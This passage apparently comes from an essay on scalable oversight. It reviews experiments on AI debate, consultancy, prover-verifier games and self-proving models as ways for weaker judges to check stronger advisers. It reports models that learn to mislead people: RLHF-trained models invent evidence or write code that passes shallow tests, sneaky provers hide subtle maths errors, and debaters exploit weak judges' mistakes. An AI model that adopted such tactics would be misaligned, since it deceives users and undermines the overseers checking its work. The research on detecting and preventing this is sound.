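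The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so neither side had pointed out the other's mistakes. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Its 16 judges had done well in a pilot and had up to five minutes for each judgment. With the passage and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.

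These experiments were a narrow test of opposition. Judges who read the advisers' arguments always saw quotations for both answers too, so the experiments measured only what the arguments added to the quotations. The judges could also search the passage themselves, so their main limitation was time.

### Debates about a hidden text

In later experiments, judges could not see the text under debate. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a story, then one argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer. The judge asked them questions and decided when to end the debate.

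The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). The judges had almost no idea of the answer beforehand. In 91% of debates, their starting confidence was within five percentage points of 50%.

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they accepted about 88% of the right answers. The odds that an answer was right therefore rose by a factor of about 2.2 when a consultant convinced the judge of it, compared with about 5.3 when the judge was convinced in a debate. But the researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time, so the advisers and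 judges in the two groups may have differed in skill or practice.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. The researchers had trained 30 recruits as judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best reasons.

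### What verified quotations do

Both experiments let advisers quote the story, and software marked which quotations were word for word. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, an adviser defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell which story was real. They tested this with an AI judge, whose accuracy fell when the advisers could argue but not quote. Accuracy was highest when the advisers could only quote, which fits the finding that quotations helped people more than arguments did.

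A verified quotation certifies only that the words appear in the story, so a single adviser can still choose misleading ones. The follow-up by Parrish and colleagues includes a question about a machine flying a group of people through space. The right answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the machine's worry that its masters would be displeased by damaged passengers, and argued that this is what bounty hunters would want. The opposing writer replied with another line: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

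The opposing writer also said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A short quotation can't prove that something is missing from a story, but the other side could refute a false claim of this kind by quoting one line. A judge therefore has some reason to believe such a claim when an able opponent leaves it unanswered.

Debate worked better even though judges saw less of the text. Michael and colleagues report that consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while the two debaters together revealed 3.5%. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent would have had a strong incentive to supply.

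Advisers can help someone who hasn't read a text much more easily than someone who lacks the skill to judge it. The judges in these experiments could read English, so they could understand the decisive line once someone showed it to them. A buyer with no time to read a 300-page contract is in the same position. But when a second dermatologist points out more features of a mole, the patient still doesn't know how much each one should count.

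### Judges with their own beliefs

The judges of these stories had no prior opinions about them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess contested claims about COVID-19, which many people have firm views about. Human and AI judges were both more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and the human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. Reliable sources could settle these claims, so the result doesn't extend to disputes about values.

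Carro and colleagues ran a larger study with 507 people, published in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror molecules and images of black holes, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. Its false counterpart was that the government had funded early research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable.

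Participants chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The participants had no source text or verified quotations, and the researchers told them not to look anything up, so they lacked both knowledge of the subject and a way to check the debaters' claims. In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest side mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A participant who doesn't already know about Concorde can't settle this dispute and has to choose which debater to believe.

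Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, where participants put questions to a single copy of Claude, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The numbers of people who changed their minds, worked out from the published percentages, make the contrast clearer:

| | Started wrong and switched | Started right and switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
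| Consultancy (80 people) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The consultant changed more minds than debate did, but people who had been right were as likely to switch as people who had been wrong, which counts as persuasion under the acceptance test. Debate mostly changed the minds of people who had been wrong. The consultant also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

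Guessing could account for more than half of the gain from debate. The debate group started well below chance, which is 50%, so accuracy would have risen by about nine points if everyone had tossed a coin after reading the debate. The group's 53 right answers out of 92 are also not clearly better than chance (p is about .18). However, if people had only been guessing again, those who started right would have switched answers as often as those who started wrong, and the two groups switched at different rates.

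Two more groups, which provide a better test, also read a debate and answered before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, it rose from about 48% to 59%, which is clearly above chance. So debate probably informed people, but only a little. When a reader was convinced that a statement was true, the odds that it was true were about 1.4 times higher, compared with about 7 times for the practised judges who had verified quotations.

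Carro and colleagues directly compared debate with consultancy only for AI judges. For human judges, they report that accuracy rose significantly with debate but not with consultancy, which doesn't establish that debate worked better. Comparing the two groups' final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, gives a p-value of about .25. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives about .03, but that comparison favours the group that started lower and had more room to improve. The table is good evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, and weaker evidence that it worked better than consultancy.

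The researchers also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. After the debate about policy in the 1970s, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, so it wasn't significantly above chance. It's unclear whether the benefit of the debate carries over to related questions. The score is close to the 57.6% for the original questions, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that it does, but their interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the related questions to 15 points better.

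The highest accuracy came from combining people's answers. After the judges had answered, the researchers put those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Although no group actually voted, the result is plausible, because a majority of three people who are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes will be right about 65% of the time. When people instead discussed the question in small groups after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% while their confidence rose.

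The design may have helped the honest side by making each debater keep to a general position throughout. The debater defending the false statement about US policy therefore also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A liar who could concede everything except the disputed point would be harder to catch. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and experts hadn't checked them.

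### When the judge is a weaker AI

Developers would like AI models to judge debates because human judgments are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and its accuracy after debate did not differ significantly from its accuracy after consultancy.

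The stronger AI judges could answer most of the questions correctly before reading the debate, so it could add little and could still mislead them. The order of the arguments affected some of the small models' judgments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it lacked ability rather than information. It therefore resembles a novice more closely than a judge who is not allowed to see a text does. No model had to defend an answer it thought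 was wrong.

Debate helped in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones, so the critic's reasons informed them.

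Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairs but did not hold in the other two. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. If a critic names an input on which a program fails, for example, the judge can work through that input. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges did less checking of their own after a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. But the second condition fits the evidence on single advisers, whose explanations mainly help when people can use them to verify an answer.

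The rebuttals added nothing measurable, and a single critique brought most of the benefit. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found something similar with AI judges that could not read the stories they were asked about. On easy questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time after hearing one consultant, 82.2% after hearing two separate consultants, one for each answer, and 82.5% after a full debate, in which the two sides could reply to each other. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing a case for each answer brought nearly all of the gain on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones, so replies seem to matter more when the question is difficult.

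### Advisers who get better at winning

More persuasive advisers could make debate safer or more dangerous, depending on whether practice improves honest or dishonest arguments more. Khan and colleagues tested this by having a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another AI found most persuasive. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the selection improved consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

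The experiment by Michael and colleagues also found this pattern. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 as the advisers, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time, and they did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Today's models are far more persuasive, so a single adviser trying to mislead is probably more dangerous than the AI consultants in that study.

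Selecting arguments applies less pressure than training a model over many rounds to win. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters this way, and the judge's accuracy improved. Carro and colleagues describe two newer experiments. In one, Kenton and colleagues (2026) compared debate training with ordinary training on an AI's feedback and provided the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. In the other, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that training against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Honest arguments and tricks can evidently improve at the same time, and the balance may depend on how easy the judge is to fool.

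### Two games of chess

Chess is a good test of missing skill because both players can see the whole board, yet a weak player still can't tell which move is best. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, an informal experiment from 2023, Alex played against a chess program with advice from three people, one honest and two trying to make him lose. Alex's strength was equivalent to a US Chess rating of 800 to 900, and the advisers' was about 1500 to 1600. With a gap that large, the stronger player wins nearly every game. The organiser estimated the program's strength at 1200 to 1300, so it would normally be a strong favourite against Alex.

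Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out whom to trust. He avoided positions that looked risky, and when all three advisers agreed on a move, he took that as a strong sign that it was good. He said the advisers suggested many moves he could recognise as good but would not have thought of himself.

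The liars also made this easier than it might have been. One gave mostly good advice to gain Alex's trust and planned to betray him later, but the program played so badly that the game ended before he could. When the honest adviser recommended a queen move that this liar also thought was best, the liar tried to steer Alex away from it by making up a concern that the queen could get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the concern was justified and that the lie had probably saved Alex from a serious mistake.

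The second game had the opposite result. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900. With time running out, one of the liars urged him to capture a piece in the corner, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max made the capture, lost his queen on the next move, and was soon checkmated. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying. He had also wrongly thought there was only one liar, and he had trouble with chess notation.

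Only these two games took place, so they can't show how often a weak player would succeed. They do suggest why advisers may help less when the gap in skill is larger. The organiser noticed that in the second game the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead, because Max couldn't follow longer sequences. They fell back on general principles, which left out the details behind the honest adviser's advice. A liar can usually find a principle to support a bad move.

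### Opposing experts in court

Courts have long relied on opposing experts. In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court named cross-examination and contrary evidence among the traditional means of attacking weak expert testimony. These methods work only if they help jurors tell weak testimony from strong, but they might instead make jurors distrust experts in general.

The psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether opposing experts help jurors in a 2008 study with mock jurors who read a trial transcript. They varied whether the defence expert's research was sound or flawed, and whether a prosecution expert disputed it. Opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general and more likely to convict, but no better at recognising flawed research, even when the prosecution expert criticised the defence expert's methods. In terms of the acceptance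 test, opposing testimony lowered both the true and the false acceptance rates.

Most of the debate experiments could not have detected this kind of doubt, because the judge had to choose one of two answers. Outside the experiments, a juror can disbelieve both experts, and a patient can doubt both of two conflicting diagnoses. The follow-up by Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain. When the researchers rewarded caution, reading the arguments and counter-arguments raised abstentions from 19.6% to 22.0%. Right answers fell by 2 percentage points and wrong answers by 0.4. These differences are too small to rule out chance, but they look more like general doubt than better judgment.

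## Can a model be trained to write explanations that a weaker reader can check?

Most people who consult an AI get one answer from one model, with no opponent to point out its mistakes. Developers could train that model to explain its answers in a way that makes mistakes easy to find. But a common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), can make mistakes harder to find. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people rate convincing wrong answers as highly as right ones, the model can raise its score just by becoming more convincing.

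### When people reward what looks right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now very old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. People judged the models' work from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

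After the models were trained, people accepted their work more often, although it was hardly more often correct. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and the share of their judgments that were wrong rose from 43% to about 58%. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the share of their judgments that were wrong rose from 31% to 46%. People spent at least as much time as before.

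The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tended to write. In one example, its program passed every test the reviewer tried but only 27% of a fuller set.

The later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. It found that the reading model had trained on only about the first tenth of a typical passage, which was too little to determine the answer in more than 85% of the examples checked. The reward models were given none of the passage. The reading model could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but it had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

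Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the reading task with full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. In that rerun, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. They still think training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead.

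The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often RLHF makes models misleading, but it does illustrate what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. A reward model without access to the passage is in much the same position as a novice, because both can judge only how well the model argues. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a similar point about references. An answer that looks sourced earns the same reward as one that is unless someone looks up the sources, and training on people's preferences omits this check because it is expensive.

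### A game between a prover and a verifier

A *prover-verifier game* trains both the adviser (the prover) and the checker (the verifier). *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one of its games, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The more powerful prover is rewarded when the verifier says "yes", whether or not there is a plus.

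During training, the two networks developed a procedure that nobody had designed. The prover sends the coordinates of a plus as a certificate, and the verifier looks at that spot. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of whatever looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it.

The procedure is reliable because the prover is sometimes rewarded for misleading the verifier. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to fool afterwards.

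It also matters whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn from any pattern in its messages, including patterns that reveal when the correct answer is "no". A prover that always wants a "yes" then does best by sending messages that contain no information. If the verifier commits first, it can refuse to say "yes" until the prover points to a real plus, and the prover's best response is to point to one whenever there is one.

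Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, without knowing which case it will have to judge, the equilibria of the game are exactly the complete and sound procedures. In an equilibrium, the prover responds as well as it can to the verifier, and the verifier could not do better by committing to something else. But the proof assumes that the verifier can carry out some complete and sound procedure. The game gives the players a reason to find such a procedure if one exists, but it can't help with questions that the verifier has no way to check.

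In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day show that the result also depends on restricting the players' strategies, for example by requiring that the prover never act at random. Without such restrictions, the game may have unsound equilibria, and some sound procedures may not be equilibria. They also propose games in which the verifier can ask follow-up questions. In theory, these questions extend what the verifier can check from problems in NP to problems in PSPACE, as a second adviser does in debate.

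They also distinguish two goals for training the verifier. One is a low average error, which still allows a prover to fool the verifier on particular questions. The other is a low worst-case error, which someone relying on a single answer would want but which is harder to achieve. In both cases the verifier learns from examples with known answers, so its reliability on new questions depends on how well its training generalises.

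### Training on school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. They used grade-school word problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. The developers had used about a thousand times more computing power to pretrain the prover than the verifier. Each round of the game went as follows:

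1. The researchers collected solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. A program marked each one by comparing its final answer with the known answer.
2. The verifier trained to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The prover trained on a separate set of problems. Its instructions told it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and its reward depended on its role, on whether its answer was right, and on the verifier's score.
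4. The researchers added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and started again with fresh copies of both models.

The table shows the reward for solutions that the verifier scored above average. Solutions with lower scores earned a fixed penalty.

| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Gains more the higher the score | Loses more the higher the score |
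| Sneaky | Loses more the higher the score | Gains more the higher the score |

The sneaky prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the next verifier trains on those solutions. A trick that works in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. The helpful prover has to convince a verifier trained on many such tricks.

In this work, a prover is *checkable* if it always gives right solutions that the verifier accepts, and no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has an equilibrium exactly when these conditions hold. Real training only approximates the ideal version, so they measured how hard each verifier was to fool by training new sneaky provers against it and counting the steps they needed to succeed. Fooling later verifiers generally took more steps, and larger verifiers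 were harder to fool.

The method can fail if the verifier learns to recognise the sneaky prover's style instead of checking the mathematics. With a different reward from the one in the table, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such distinct styles that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can then score well by rejecting anything in the sneaky style, but this won't help it catch a wrong solution written in the helpful style. With the reward in the table, the styles became hard to tell apart in later rounds.

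The verifier's size also matters. With a verifier ten times smaller than the main verifier, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds of training, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

As training went on, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One of its later solutions is to a problem about two flatmates who need to paint 1,150 square feet and share the cost equally. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The prover divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and concludes that each person owes $100. The right quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and owe $75 each. The other steps follow from the wrong quotient, so a reader who checks only some of the steps may well miss the mistake.

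### What happened with human readers

To find out whether people also benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 paid contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

For comparison, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training, most were unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors checking such solutions as they did checking those from less heavily trained provers.

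Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of the game. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems. The game therefore preserved legibility while the prover improved, but it didn't make solutions easier to judge than the original model's. Those were already fairly easy to follow because the original model had trained on mathematics written by people.

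The contractors' accuracy combines the true and false acceptance rates, which the acceptance test keeps separate, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't show which rate changed. Suppose half the solutions are right and the contractors judge 80% of all solutions correctly. They could reach that accuracy by accepting 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, in which case their acceptance triples the odds that a solution is right. They could also reach it by accepting 70% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and then their acceptance multiplies the odds by seven.

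The wrong solutions in this test were also the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only a smaller pilot tested people on the sneaky prover's solutions. Its ten participants had a minute for each solution, and they became worse at judging them in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result, and the researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed. It is still some reason for concern, because the same training that keeps honest solutions readable also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. The verifier can learn from those mistakes in the next round, but the human reader never sees them.

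Like the tennis club's treasurer, many of the contractors could probably have solved the problems with more time. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training can help people who lack time, but it provides little evidence about people who lack the knowledge to judge each step.

### Does a checkable answer have to be a worse one?

The prover trained in the game solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, training with the game produced about half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the game's prover and 80% for the other.

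Part of the loss may come from using the same text to find the answer and to explain it. A model that reasons in writing may need false starts and shortcuts to find the answer, and these make the text harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and having a second turn its working into a readable solution, much as the bookkeeper found the mistake in the tennis club's accounts one way and explained it another.

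Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a *solver* only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's working as a checkable solution with the same answer. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. As before, a verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

Kim and Lee prove that an ideal version of this game is in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translation whenever that answer is right, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. The theorem holds even if the solver makes mistakes, in which case the translator has to argue for a wrong answer and the verifier has to reject it.

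They tested the method on school mathematics with small open models:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only to be right | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappeared because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which made it about as accurate as the solver. But 43% of the translations had wrong answers, and it is harder to establish whether a reader can tell which ones to reject. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and better organised as training went on.

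The ordinary game may also have done worse than it had to because, as Kim and Lee point out, its prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. This could account for much of the loss. A fairer comparison would let that prover reason first and then show both systems' solutions to human readers.

### A verifier that stays the same

The verifiers in these games learn, so they may not reject the next wrong solution. *Self-Proving Models*, which Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this problem by using a fixed verifier that people write in advance. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the model learns to convince this verifier, which then checks every answer the model gives after training.

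Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers shows how this can work. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and adds that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier does two things:

1. It checks that 21 divides both numbers. It does, since 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21.
2. It checks the equation. This works too, since 3,234 − 3,213 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the right-hand side of the equation, so it must divide 21 and cannot be larger than 21. An answer of 7 would have passed the first check, but the model could not have written 7 as a whole-number combination of 1,071 and 462, because every such combination is a multiple of 21.

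The verifier is sound whatever the model does, so training can't teach the model to get wrong answers accepted. If training goes badly, the user gets fewer accepted answers, but the accepted ones are still right. Completeness isn't guaranteed, so a model that usually proves its answers may fail on a particular question. Researchers can measure how often this happens only on questions like those they have tested.

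Training a model to supply a certificate with its answer does escape the dilemma. Someone who can multiply but has never learned how to find a greatest common divisor can check the answer by hand, so the explanation informs them. But this depends on the certificate, and training only makes the model better at supplying it. Someone first has to write a verifier that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and nobody knows how to do that for most medical or financial advice.

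Learned verifiers are an attempt to check tasks whose requirements nobody can practically state in full for a formal checker. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of a program whose requirements are partly in ordinary language and partly common knowledge. They hypothesise that letting the verifier learn how to check is the best way to handle real tasks like this. However, the user no longer has a guarantee for each answer.

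### Does the verifier resemble the reader?

When the verifier is a small trained model, people benefit only if solutions that are easy for the model to check are also easy for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised by how well this seemed to hold for school mathematics. A 2026 review of this research by Zhang and colleagues still cited only one source of evidence from human readers, the experiment with the contractors.

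Most research on harder questions has used weaker models as the readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic. They showed the beginning of each to two much weaker models, which then tried to finish the problem. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help the weaker models slightly less (correlation −0.39).

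That pattern is weak, with a correlation of only about −0.17 when calculated from the 12 models' overall rankings. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for how much its reasoning helped, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. So the study doesn't show that better models are necessarily harder to follow.

Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest that short solutions can be hard to check. Some of the models with the briefest reasoning helped the weaker models least, perhaps because they left out steps that a weaker reader needs. However, the study measured this only with reasoning that led to right answers, and reasoning that helps a reader reach a right answer may not help them reject a wrong one. In a separate test, models whose reasoning was more helpful also tended to be easier for weak models to check on mathematics and logic,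 but the relationship was weaker on factual questions.

The verifier's failure on expert questions in *Trust but Verify* suggests that a lack of knowledge is harder to make up for than a lack of time. A prover could learn to spell out more steps, but the verifier would still have to know whether the factual claims in those steps were true.

People also have weaknesses that a small model may not share. A contractor might trust an invented statistic because it sounds authoritative, while the verifier ignores it. Using such statistics would then earn the sneaky prover no extra reward, and the training wouldn't reveal that they fool people. Developers could include human judgments in the game, but people are slow and expensive, and they would need to judge the sneaky prover's new tricks in every round.

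Developers need to know the answers to enough questions like the user's, but not the answer to the user's question itself. For example, a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, so a developer could run the game on photographs of past patients' moles. Kirchner and colleagues also hope that training on varied subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they could not test this because they trained on only one set of problems.

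Even so, a verifier trained on thousands of moles would learn how often harmless ones are lopsided, which the patient still wouldn't know. The verifier might therefore be able to check explanations that the patient can't. The contractors didn't have this problem, because they already knew the arithmetic that the verifier had to learn.

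## Can an explanation teach the listener enough to judge?

When teaching works, it enables listeners to judge reasons they couldn't judge before. For example, a patient who doesn't know how often harmless moles are lopsided could learn it. The dilemma leaves this out because it divides listeners into those who can judge an adviser's reasons and those who can't, and assumes that hearing the reasons never moves anyone from one group to the other.

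Such a listener needed the explanation to become an expert, even if they don't need it afterwards. A defender of the dilemma could still reply that an adviser who teaches people how to judge can teach them badly. For example, if a salesman's fund has low fees and a ten-year record, he can tell the tennis club's treasurer that good funds have both, and the treasurer will approve his fund. To find out whether the treasurer can now judge funds, someone has to ask the treasurer about funds the salesman didn't choose.

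### An exam the adviser can't choose

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a test of this kind in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017). People have understood an explanation, on this view, only if they can then answer new questions about the subject. Armstrong worries about AI statements that are true but misleading, for example that a plan will reduce cancer, when it will do so by killing everyone. The exam uses two AIs, a teacher and an invigilator:

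1. The examiners draw up an enormous list of yes-or-no questions that both AIs, on what they know so far, consider close to 50–50. The list also includes the opposite of each question, so half of the right answers are "yes".
2. The teacher receives new evidence and explains to a person what follows from it.
3. The person leaves the teacher, and the examiners pick one question at random.
4. The invigilator, which knows neither the new evidence nor what the teacher said, rewrites the question in words the person can understand.
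5. The person answers without further help, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

An exam after every conversation would take too long, so Armstrong would hold it as an occasional surprise.

If the teacher tells the person to always answer "no", the person will score only 50%. Memorising answers barely helps, because someone who knows 1,000 answers out of a million and guesses the rest will score 50.05% on average. The invigilator can't reveal the answer, because it doesn't have the answer.

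A commenter pointed out a possible loophole, in which the teacher has the person memorise a coded summary as a row of imagined objects. The invigilator could then turn a question about proteins into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color", and the person might answer correctly without knowing anything about proteins. Armstrong accepted that this could work but thought it brittle, since both AIs would have to know the exact code. A short summary also helps more when many questions depend on the same fact. If one fact settles a fifth of the yes-or-no questions, someone who knows only that fact and guesses the rest will score about 60%.

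The exam covers only what is on the list, so if nobody has defined "people are still alive" precisely enough to include it, a person could pass without realising that the cancer plan is lethal. If the answer key comes from the teacher's own conclusions, a person who passes may have learned the teacher's mistakes.

A simpler version of the test uses only new questions with known answers, without any AIs. Shymanski and colleagues used this method in their Social Security experiment. Carro and colleagues also used it when they asked people related questions after debates, and people did not score clearly above chance on them.

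### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

Some of the best evidence that an explanation can teach very skilled people comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any human. They searched its internal activity for patterns that guide its plans, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. They then gave four grandmasters positions chosen to illustrate these patterns. Three of the grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the world rankings.

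Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and finally tried new positions based on the same patterns. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the analysis | After, on new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
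| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move lures the pawn forward and weakens the defence of Black's king, enough in one continuation to justify giving up the queen. The analysis consisted only of moves, but the grandmaster could see from them why the detour was clever. The same player had missed all four of the initial positions based on this pattern and got two of the four new ones right.

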